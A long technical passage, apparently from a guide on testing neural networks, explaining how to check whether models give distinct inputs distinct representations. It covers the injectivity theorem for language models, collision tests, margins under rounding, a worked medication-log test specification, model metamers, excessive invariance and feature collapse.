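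Longer contexts can also make representations harder to keep separate. As von Strauss lengthened the texts from 16 to 512 tokens, the last-token state tended to move less per changed token in the hardest pairs. Many deployed systems read far more than 512 tokens, so the test should use texts as long as those the system will receive.

### Which distinctions to keep

A network doesn't need to separate every pair of inputs. "Give Ana 5 mg at 8 a.m." and "At 8 a.m., Ana gets 5 mg" call for the same action, so a reader trained on the first wording should also work on the second. If a network gave every sentence a random vector, all the sentences would be far apart, but training the reader on the first wording would not help it interpret the second.

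Neuroscientists describe the same trade-off in brains. According to *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), random activity patterns are easy to tell apart but generalise poorly, while codes that keep only what the current task needs generalise well but are inflexible. Flies show why some overlap helps. A fly represents odours with about 2,000 cells, and each odour activates a small group of them. If each odour had just one cell, the codes would never overlap, but as *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* points out, the fly would miss an odour whenever the cell for that odour failed to respond. The response to an odour also varies between encounters, and overlap between these responses helps the fly recognise the odour.

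A code can escape much of the trade-off by giving each property its own direction. Suppose the first number in a vector encodes the dose and the second encodes the wording:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| 5 mg, first wording | (0, 0) |
| 5 mg, second wording | (0, 3) |
| 50 mg, second wording | (1, 3) |

The two 5 mg sentences are 3 apart, while the second and third sentences, which give different doses, are only 1 apart. A nearest-neighbour reader with the first and third sentences as its labelled examples will classify the second as 50 mg, a tenfold error. A linear reader that uses only the first number gets every sentence right, so the dose is readable even though the code would fail a test based on distances alone. A better requirement is that a reader trained on one wording still works on another.

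The theorem that different prompts almost always get different last-token states also applies to paraphrases. A requirement that paraphrases share a representation should therefore mean that their vectors lie within a stated tolerance or that a stated reader gives the same answer for both.

The specification needs to list the distinctions the network must keep and those it may drop. For medication records, the first list would include the patient, drug, amount, unit, time and which entry is the latest. The second might include politeness, phrasing and the order of entries about different patients. The lists depend on the job. For example, an assistant that must quote a doctor's order exactly also has to keep the phrasing.

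### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the network passes $n$ independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 3,000 test cases fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If the 3,000 cases are split into six families of 500, the bound for each family rises to about 0.6%.

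A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would need roughly 4,750 cases to support the same 0.1%. The tester should fix the number of cases and the number of permitted failures before the test starts. Otherwise, they can keep adding cases until the result looks good. The scoring must also be able to catch failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about trials that report no harm. The tester can check this by planting wrong answers and seeing whether the scoring flags them.

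The bound depends on the number of independent cases. If a tester makes 3,000 cases by putting 50 sets of names into each of 60 templates, and failures depend entirely on the template, the test has only 60 independent cases and the bound is about 5%. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* likewise warns that ten samples from each of 100 volunteers provide less certainty than one from each of 1,000.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so dividing 3 by the total number of pairs can make the bound on the collision rate too low. The 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues collected form about 5 billion pairs, which would give a bound of 6 in 10 billion. But each prompt appears in 99,999 of those pairs, so anything unusual about it affects all of them. By the ISO/IEC rule, $n$ people provide only $n/2$ fully independent comparisons between different people. For 100,000 prompts, that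 means 50,000 pairs and a bound of 0.006%. The remaining pairs add information, but how much depends on how failures cluster.

Suppose that 3 in every 100,000 prompts share one representation, so that 9 in every 10 billion random pairs collide. A test of 5 billion independent pairs would miss these collisions about 1% of the time. A test of all the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 random prompts would miss them about 20% of the time, because that is how often the sample would contain fewer than two of the prompts that collide.

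A reader's errors can cluster much more, because if it misreads one prompt, it may get every pair containing that prompt wrong. If it misreads 1 prompt in 100,000, about 1 pair in 50,000 fails, but 37% of samples of 100,000 prompts would contain no misread prompts and so show no failures.

Even a very large sample provides little evidence about inputs that the sampling almost never produces. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two vocabulary items had exactly the same starting vector, any two prompts that differed only by swapping one item for the other would collide. Random web texts almost never differ in just that way, so a test could compare billions of pairs without finding a collision. Testers also have to construct difficult inputs deliberately, because an attacker needs only one colliding pair.

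### A worked specification

This section uses the example of an assistant that reads a hospital ward's medication log and answers questions such as "What dose is Ana due at 8?" Each test log covers eight patients, each with a different current dose. The thresholds below are illustrative, not clinical standards.

The main requirement is that the assistant answers questions about 3,000 independent logs without an error for each family of inputs in the table. The test must use the same precision and log length as deployment. For each family, the table also gives a measurement that helps locate a fault.

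| Input family | Change to the log | Floor for the answer | Extra measurement | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped doses | Ana and Ben exchange doses | 50%, from knowing both doses but not whose is whose | Linear reader of the dose from the last-token state | 99% correct on new names |
| Small edits | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg", or "mg" becomes "mcg" (micrograms) | 50%, from guessing between the two versions | Distance between last-token states at every layer | At least 4 times the largest shift from 8-bit rounding |
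| Corrections | A later entry changes Ana's dose | 50%, from finding Ana but ignoring the order | Linear reader of the current dose from the last-token state | 99% correct on new names |
| Similar names | The log includes Ana Ruiz and Ana Reis | 50%, from using only the first name | Linear reader of the surname from the vector at the end of each entry | 99% correct on new entries |
| Same facts | Entries change wording or order | 12.5%, from guessing among the eight doses | The reader from the first row, without retraining | Within 1 percentage point of its original score |

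The first four families test distinctions the network should keep, and the last tests distinctions it may drop. The second row requires a distance of four times the largest shift. Twice the largest shift would be just enough to rule out a collision, so this leaves a safety factor of two.

Most of these floors are far above blind guessing, and decoys can also raise the floor. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) hid four pairs among decoys that reused the same keys. Blind guessing would be right 1.9% of the time, but choosing at random from the original pairs would be right about 26%. Logs with corrections have the same structure, because the old and new doses both appear under Ana's name.

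To keep the cases independent, the tester should ask one scored question per log and use new patients, wording and layout each time. The tester should also randomize names and the order of entries, and keep the model version fixed. ISO/IEC requires results from artificial and real data to be reported separately. This makes sense here too, because invented logs may be tidier than the ones nurses write.

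Each of the five families also has its own bound. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the tester can replace the 3 in $3/n$ with $\ln(5/0.05) \approx 4.6$, which means about 4,600 clean logs per family instead of 3,000.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how often people use the assistant. At 2,000 questions a day, it would allow up to two wrong doses daily. Lowering the bound for a single family to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean logs. If a hospital can't accept the 0.1% rate and can't collect that many logs, it would do better to have ordinary software look up and display the dose.

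## Checking for collisions and measuring the distance between representations

A tester can check whether two inputs get different representations by comparing the vectors directly, without training a reader. This check is still needed despite the theorem that different prompts almost always get different last-token states, because the theorem doesn't account for rounding. The tester also has to measure how far apart the vectors are and compare that distance with the errors the system will make.

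### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues presented the theorem at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It concerns a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $r(s;\theta)$ for its last-token state on the prompt $s$. The starting weights come at random from a continuous distribution, and training takes any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Then, with probability one, the following holds for every pair of prompts:

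$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

A function that always maps different inputs to different outputs is *injective*. Some models do give different inputs the same representation, but the chance of drawing one is zero, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

The proof begins with the smoothness of the model's components. A function is *real-analytic* if a power series reproduces it exactly around every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do the functions built by adding, multiplying or chaining them. A transformer with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside its feed-forward networks) is one long chain of this kind, so its last-token state is a real-analytic function of its weights. The squared distance between the states of two prompts is real-analytic too:

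$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. Random weights fall outside such a set with probability one.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows why smoothness matters. It multiplies its input, either 1 or 2, by $w$ and applies an activation function. ReLU, which has a sharp corner, turns negative numbers into zero, so every negative $w$ makes the two inputs collide. SiLU, the smooth function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, gives equal outputs only at $w = 0$ and $w \approx -0.88$. The probability that a randomly drawn weight exactly equals either value is zero.

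The proof must also rule out pairs of prompts that collide under every setting of the weights. Finding one setting that separates a pair is enough to rule it out, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for each kind of pair. For prompts that differ in length or in their last token, they set the weights so that every layer passes its input on unchanged. The last-token state is then the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and these vectors can be chosen so that the two prompts have different sums.

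If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, the construction uses one attention head. For example, the statement about Pete and Ann and its swapped version, each followed by "Who loves pie?", first differ at the third word, which is "jam" in one and "pie" in the other. The head puts nearly all its weight on that position and copies a number that depends on the word there, so the final states differ.

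The vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. Even combined, the collision sets for these pairs have zero volume, so random starting weights fall outside all of them.

Training could undo this if an update moved many different weight settings to one where inputs collide. In the one-weight network, suppose the training loss is $w^2/2$, whose gradient is $w$. A step of size 1 moves every $w$ to $w - w = 0$, where the inputs collide. A step of size 0.5 halves $w$, so weights that were spread out stay spread out.

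For a transformer, the following determinant measures how much an update stretches or shrinks a small region of weight space:

$$\det\big(I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L(\theta)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A determinant of zero means the update flattens the region. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the determinant is positive when all the weights are zero and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Since the determinant is real-analytic, it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, the update is locally reversible, so the weights still follow a continuous distribution after each step and the same argument applies again.

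### How well the assumptions fit real models

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover models with ReLU. Most current models meet this assumption. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them use smooth functions.

The assumption about training is less realistic. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, including on small batches of data. Von Strauss extended it to any update rule that doesn't flatten regions of weight space, and argues that this includes Adam, a widely used optimiser. But the extension excludes training that caps the size of the gradients or stores weights at low precision, both of which are common.

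The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. Llama, Mistral and many other current models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys. In these models, if a prompt repeats a single token, every position starts with the same vector and so has the same value. Attention averages these values, so it outputs that same value whatever the attention weights are. The same is true at every later layer, so in exact arithmetic a token repeated twice gives the same last-token state as that token repeated three times. A special token at the start of every prompt breaks this symmetry, so testers should confirm that the deployed system adds one.

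### What the collision tests found

Nikolaou and colleagues drew the 100,000 prompts for their collision test from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They counted any two last-token states within $10^{-6}$ of each other as a collision and found none in any model at any layer. The table shows the smallest distances they report:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
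|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 14B, 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The paper's appendix gives a second criterion, under which two states collide if every pair of matching numbers agrees to within about one part in 100,000. This can be much looser than the first criterion. If all 4,096 numbers in a state are around 1, two states can be 0.0006 apart and still count as a collision. No pair met this criterion either, but a report of "no collisions" needs to state its tolerance because the criteria can differ this much.

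In Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were mostly Python files identical except for extra blank lines at the end, so they would not worry most users.

The test that added every possible token to ten close prompts is also less demanding than its size suggests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model. Gemma's vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs of tokens, so ten prompts give about 343 billion comparisons, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 13 billion.

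The Gemma figure also implies that the test compared each prompt's continuations only with one another. Those continuations are among the easiest prompts to separate because they differ in their last token, which feeds directly into the last-token state. A harder test would add the same token to two different prompts, so that any difference between their last-token states has to come through attention. With ten prompts and every token in Gemma's vocabulary, this would take only about 12 million comparisons.

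Another of their experiments does test differences that arrive through attention. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, but the closest two last-token states in the final layer were 6.2 apart in Llama, 3.5 in Mistral and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. So the last-token state keeps traces of text that has no bearing on the next word. But the passages were unrelated, so this experiment doesn't show how well the state preserves a single changed word.

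The reported minima also disagree with one another. Nikolaou and colleagues tested three of the models again to see what happens when the weights are rounded. The table compares the final-layer minima from both tests:

| Model | Unrounded, first test | Unrounded, rounding test | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
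| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The two unrounded columns should match, but they differ for all three models, by a factor of two for Llama. Different samples of prompts could explain this, since one unusually close pair is enough to lower a minimum. A sample can also miss the closest pair, so its minimum can overestimate the smallest distance among all possible prompts but not underestimate it.

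Nikolaou and colleagues also write that rounding the weights more than doubles the minimum distance. This is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits, where the distance grows by a factor of 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. Even a doubling wouldn't necessarily mean better separation, because rounding may just have made all the vectors longer.

### Why some long prompts must collide

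With finite precision, counting alone shows that some long prompts must collide. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it holds 65,536 bits and can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token in a prompt carries up to $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. The prompts of length $n$ outnumber the possible states once

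$$n > \frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}862$$

There are about 16,000 possible 3,863-token prompts for every possible state, and each additional token multiplies that number by 128,256. This is true of any network with these dimensions, regardless of training.

Almost all of these prompts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Ordinary text carries less information per token because each word is partly predictable from the words before it. If it carries about 3 bits per token, collisions among ordinary texts become unavoidable only beyond about 22,000 tokens, where there are more such texts than possible representations. Many current models accept much longer texts.

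If two texts collide, so that their final-layer states at the last token are identical, the model must give both the same probabilities for the next token. Its predictions for the token after that may still differ, because attention can draw on the keys and values stored at every earlier position, and these may not be the same for the two texts.

Counting doesn't rule out collisions between shorter prompts. Their states may still be close enough to round to the same numbers, as with the converging sequences that Barbero and colleagues constructed.

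### The margin and the noise it tolerates

A set of representations tolerates any error smaller than half its margin, as von Strauss proved. If $F(s)$ is the representation of input $s$, the margin is

$$m = \min_{s \neq s'} \lVert F(s) - F(s') \rVert$$

If an error moves each vector by at most $r$, two vectors that start at least $m$ apart end up at least $m - 2r$ apart, so they stay distinct as long as $r$ is below $m/2$. This bound can't be raised, because an error of exactly $m/2$ can move the two closest vectors to their midpoint, where they collide.

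For Llama's final-layer minimum of 0.620, the tolerated error is 0.31. This limit is set by the worst case, in which the error pushes two neighbours straight towards each other. Random errors are much less dangerous because they spread over all 4,096 dimensions. A random error of length 0.31 typically moves a vector only about 0.31/64 ≈ 0.005 towards its neighbour, and the error would have to be about 20 long to typically carry the vector past the halfway point. A tester who finds errors larger than half the margin therefore can't guarantee that the inputs stay distinguishable, but hasn't shown that the network will confuse any of them.

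The guarantee also requires the true minimum distance, which researchers don't always report. Von Strauss finds the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and reports the value that 1% of prompts fall below. This value is more stable than the minimum, but in a sample of 100,000 prompts, about 1,000 have a neighbour closer than this value. A test report should give both the minimum and the 1% value.

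Comparing margins between layers or models requires a correction for scale. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the margin by 10, but the inputs are no easier to tell apart if the errors grow in proportion, so Von Strauss divides the margin by the average length of the vectors. In the Llama and Qwen models, the vectors grow longer with depth, often sharply in the last few layers, while the corrected margin stays roughly flat. Much of the increase with depth that Nikolaou and colleagues found may therefore reflect longer vectors rather than better separation. The uncorrected margin is still the right one to compare with an error of fixed size.

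A good margin doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured its corrected margin during training. The margin stayed at about 0.2, close to its value before training. The untrained network couldn't yet predict text, but it kept the prompts about as far apart as the trained one did.

### Distance per changed token

The margin treats a pair of prompts that differ in one token the same as a pair that differ in every token. The *co-Lipschitz constant* takes the size of the change into account. It is the smallest distance between two representations per changed token:

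$$\alpha = \min_{s \neq s'} \frac{\lVert F(s) - F(s') \rVert}{\text{number of positions where } s \text{ and } s' \text{ differ}}$$

Both prompts must have the same number of tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, any two prompts that differ in five positions have representations at least 0.5 apart, so the representations can still be told apart if each is off by less than 0.25.

Von Strauss estimates $\alpha$ from 50,000 random pairs at each layer and reports the value that 1% of the ratios fall below. This estimate drops as texts get longer, especially in the larger models, which is the evidence for the earlier point that longer texts are harder to keep apart.

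The way the pairs were chosen weakens this conclusion. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the estimate is roughly the distance between their representations divided by their length. Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances in GPT-2 and Gemma level off once prompts reach a moderate length. If the distance stays the same while the length grows from 16 to 512 tokens, the estimate falls by a factor of 32, even when the model responds just as strongly to a single changed word.

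A more informative test changes a known number of tokens in each prompt, say one, two, four and eight, and measures how far the last-token state moves each time. It should also vary how far the change is from the end of the prompt, since the model has to carry the difference across that distance. If a one-word change 4,000 tokens back moves the state less than rounding does, the state can't be relied on to preserve that change.

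### Rounding activations and rounding weights

The half-margin rule also gives a safe level of rounding. Suppose the system rounds each of the $d$ numbers in a state to the nearest multiple of a step $\delta$. No number moves by more than $\delta/2$, so the whole state moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Von Strauss requires this to be less than half the margin:

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\delta}{2} < \frac{m}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

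With $m = 0.620$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the step must be below 0.620/64, or about 0.0097.

The number of bits needed for such a small step depends on the range they must cover. If the largest absolute value in a layer is $R$, then $b$ bits can divide the range from $-R$ to $R$ into steps of $2R/(2^b - 1)$. To keep the step below 0.0097, $R$ must be below about 1.24 at 8 bits and about 0.073 at 4 bits.

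This helps explain why von Strauss found 1,713 collisions with 4-bit activations and none with 8-bit ones. The test used a single step for each layer, set by the largest number in any of that layer's states. Suppose this number is 100. At 4 bits, the step is 13.3, so every number between −6.7 and 6.7 becomes zero. Two states that differ only in numbers within this range become identical. At 8 bits, the step is 0.78, so many of these differences survive.

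A step of 0.78 is far above the safe limit of 0.0097, but it doesn't make a collision certain, because two states collide only if all 4,096 of their numbers round to the same values. Most of the 4-bit collisions were in the deeper layers, where the vectors are longest.

The collisions happened because the rounding step was too coarse, not because there were too few possible states. At 4 bits per number, a state holds 16,384 bits, so possible prompts outnumber possible states only from a length of 966 tokens, and von Strauss's fixed-length prompts had at most 512. Using a separate step for each position in the vector, or a step that ignores rare extreme values, would preserve more differences between states. The collisions are therefore evidence about one rounding method, and other 4-bit methods need their own tests.

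Rounding only the weights preserves small differences between inputs, because each activation combines thousands of products of a rounded weight and an unrounded input. For example, if a weight of 0.52 is rounded to 0.5 and its input changes from 3.000 to 3.001, the product still changes from 1.5000 to 1.5005.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that result. It holds "with probability one", which allows exceptions on any set of weights with zero volume. Rounded weights can take only finitely many values, so they form such a set, and the theorem may fail for all of them. For example, if the software also rounds the vectors that represent the tokens, two rare tokens may end up with the same vector and become interchangeable. A tester can easily check for this by looking for duplicate rows in the rounded table of token vectors.

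### Running the check

For a model with 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, 100,000 prompts produce about 26 gigabytes of last-token states at 16 bits per number. A tester can store them all and process one layer at a time:

1. **Remove duplicates after splitting the texts into tokens.** Different texts can become identical when the software cuts them to a maximum length, and these would look like collisions.
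2. **Look for exact collisions with a hash.** A hash turns each state into a short code, and identical states always get the same code. This takes 100,000 calculations per layer instead of 5 billion comparisons. Von Strauss used this method on both the original and the rounded states.
3. **Find each state's nearest neighbour.** Record the smallest distance, the 1% value, the average vector length and the texts of the closest pairs. The texts show whether the closest pairs differ in something important or only in blank lines.
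4. **Measure the system's own error.** Run the same prompts alone and in batches with others, and on each type of hardware the system will use. These changes can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so the way it rounds them. The largest shift in any state is the error to compare with half the margin.
5. **Plant some known collisions.** Copy a few states under new labels, and add copies shifted by slightly less than the stated tolerance. The hash should find all the exact copies, and the nearest-neighbour search should find both kinds.

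Suppose the smallest distance is 0.620 and the largest shift is 0.05. The shift is well below half the smallest distance, 0.31, so errors of this size can't merge any two states in the test set. If the shift were 0.4, the tester would check whether the error moves each of the closest pairs towards each other. A pair that differs only in blank lines may not matter, but for a pair with different doses, the tester would need higher precision or a different way of storing the dose.

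## Searching for different inputs that the network treats as the same

Random sampling can miss the closest pair, and with images it almost certainly will. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a typical classifier turns them into 1,000 scores, one per category. The image can therefore change in roughly 149,500 independent directions without changing any of the scores. Each photograph belongs to a huge set of images with identical scores, but two photographs picked at random almost never belong to the same set, so a tester has to construct such pairs.

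### How the search works

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, set out a procedure for images and sounds. For images, it has five steps:

1. **Fix the target.** Run the network on a natural image and record its activations $A$ at one layer.
2. **Start elsewhere.** Begin with random noise, which doesn't favour any kind of object.
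3. **Change the input.** Keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$, where $A'$ is the new image's activations. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps, halving the largest permitted step every 3,000.
4. **Check the match.** Keep the image only if its activations match the target far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network puts both images in the same category.
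5. **Check that the inputs differ.** Show people the new image for 0.3 seconds and ask them to choose among 16 categories.

The match is approximate, so each pair is a collision within a tolerance. If each layer takes input only from the one before it, an exact match at one layer guarantees a match at every later layer. In a language model, however, two texts can have the same last-token state at a middle layer and different ones later, because attention brings in vectors from other positions. A tester searching for texts should therefore match the final-layer state.

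Starting the search from noise shows what the network ignores in general. To find a harmful confusion, a tester can instead start from a second real input, such as an image from another category, and change it as little as possible until its activations match those of the first input.

### Excessive invariance

A network is *invariant* to a change that leaves its output the same. A classifier should be invariant to lighting but not to the object in the picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the failure as a pair of inputs $x$ and $x^*$ for which

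$$G(x) = G(x^*) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x) \neq o(x^*)$$

Here $G$ is the part of the network under test and $o$ is the judgement of a person or another trusted source.

Jacobsen and colleagues found pairs of different images with the same scores, without a search, by building a classifier that can run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the image. The first numbers are the category scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier's error rate on the photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search on ResNet-152, another standard network, also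 found such pairs, but their scores matched only approximately.

A reversible network never gives two different inputs the same full vector, so these pairs match only in their scores and aren't evidence that the network lost information. A second classifier, trained on the numbers in the vector that the original classification ignored, identified the categories better than the scores did, so the network had kept the distinction without using it.

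Jacobsen and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a correct prediction but not the use of every relevant clue. They added one pixel to each training image of a digit, at a location that gave away the answer. An ordinary network made no errors in training, but its error rate rose to 74% on test images without the pixel. A new loss that discouraged category information in the ignored numbers cut the reversible network's error from 57% to 35%. The paper's headline improvement of about 38 percentage points is larger because it compares the 35% result with that of the worst conventionally trained network, which had a different architecture.

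A common defence can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. The defence trains a network to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image. If some of those images belong to another category, the defence trains the network to ignore the difference.

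### Model metamers

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather and colleagues call the inputs from their search *model metamers* because they differ from the original but produce nearly the same activations.

The experiments covered ten image classifiers, with about 20 people in each. People recognised metamers from early layers, which resembled the original images. Their recognition of metamers from the last layers fell close to the chance level of 6%, although the networks classified the metamers as reliably as natural images. Networks trained without category labels showed the same pattern, as did two speech networks when people had to pick a spoken word from 793 options.

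Poor matching doesn't explain these results, because the activations typically had correlations close to 1 with their targets, and the quality of the match didn't predict how recognisable a metamer was. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network. Testers can therefore use other networks to screen metamers cheaply before paying people to judge them.

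Training against small malicious changes made the metamers more recognisable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. The two searches cover different regions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Jacobsen's finding. Jacobsen looked for changes of category close to a real image, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and could end far from any real image. The defence may add unwanted invariance near real images and remove it farther away. Testing for both effects requires both searches.

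The search method also affects what the metamers look like. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients. For late layers of standard networks, it found images that were farther from the original than metamers, yet much easier for other networks to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but obtained natural-looking ones by matching several networks at once. The unrecognisable images still prove that the network treats them as matching the original, but they don't show what a typical matching input looks like, because each method samples only part of the set.

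A network can also pass this test without being useful. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that just copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

### Feature collapse

Some collisions involve inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *feature collapse*, the network gives these unfamiliar inputs the same representations as familiar ones. Any later step that estimates familiarity from the representation will then be overconfident.

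van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. Training squashed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. Nothing in the task penalised this, because the clusters remained separate.

The networks they studied pass their representations to a Gaussian process, a predictor whose confidence depends on how close an input is to the training examples. The training objective contains a penalty, $\log \lvert K + \sigma^2 I \rvert$, where $K$ lists the similarities between training representations and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. For two inputs with similarity $k$ and a noise level of 0.01, the determinant is

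$$(1.01)^2 - k^2$$

It falls from 1.02 when $k = 0$ to 0.04 when $k = 0.99$. The objective therefore rewards pushing representations together, except where that would make the predictions worse.

The usual remedy limits how much the network $f$ can shrink or stretch distances:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation. Designers can penalise gradients that stray from a set size, build the network from reversible layers, or combine *residual connections* with *spectral normalisation*. A residual connection adds a layer's input $x$ to its result $g(x)$, so the layer outputs $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation scales the weights to limit how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by at most a factor of 0.5, the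 layer keeps at least half the original distance between any two inputs. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum is only about a thousandth of the original distance, so different inputs can't have identical representations but can still have very similar ones.

van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the remedy by training networks on small pictures of animals and vehicles, then adding photographs of house numbers. They measured how often a random house number got a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar picture. For one method, this figure was 49.8% without the constraint, no better than chance, and 95.9% with it. For another, it rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most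 of the protection to residual connections. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

Ordinary accuracy can't reveal the problem. In a toy example in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), a network with collapsed features was as accurate as one without them. A network that preserves distances may also fail to preserve the right distinctions. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the designer has to choose how to measure distance between inputs, and that spectral normalisation uses straight-line distance. For images, this compares pixels one by one, so shifting a whole photograph slightly may change it more by this measure than removing a small but important object.

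*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to *neural collapse*, the tendency of classifiers to give all members of a category nearly the same representation. Its method is meant to avoid retraining by working on already trained classifiers.

### Image pairs that vision-language models confuse

Testers can also use a second network to find pairs of real images that the first may treat as the same, instead of constructing new images. The MMVP-VLM benchmark contains pairs that are close together in CLIP's representation but far apart in DINOv2's, a model trained on images alone. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, such as orientation and quantity. A model gets credit for a pair only if it assigns the correct captions to both images.

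*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP got 17 of the 135 pairs right (12.59%). Adjusting its image representations to resemble DINOv2's raised the score to 21 pairs (15.56%). Guessing between two captions for each image would get about 34 pairs right. CLIP can score below that because it tends to give two images with nearly identical vectors the same caption, which always makes the pair wrong. The low score also reflects how the benchmark's creators chose the pairs, so it doesn't show how often CLIP confuses ordinary images.

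A second network can flag a pair of inputs, but a person or the requirements of the task must determine whether the pair should be separate. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels may be alike in so many other ways that a high similarity is justified.

Another approach is to change inputs in ways whose effect on meaning is known in advance. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) used rules to create paraphrases of image captions and versions with a different meaning, then measured how strongly models matched each one to the image. Of nine models, EVA02-CLIP and the large OpenCLIP models best combined stable scores for paraphrases with lower scores for false captions. The SigLIP models had trouble with captions whose attributes had been changed, a weakness that standard benchmarks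 had not revealed. This method needs no access to a model's internals, but it can find only confusions between captions that its rules can produce.

### Long, repetitive texts

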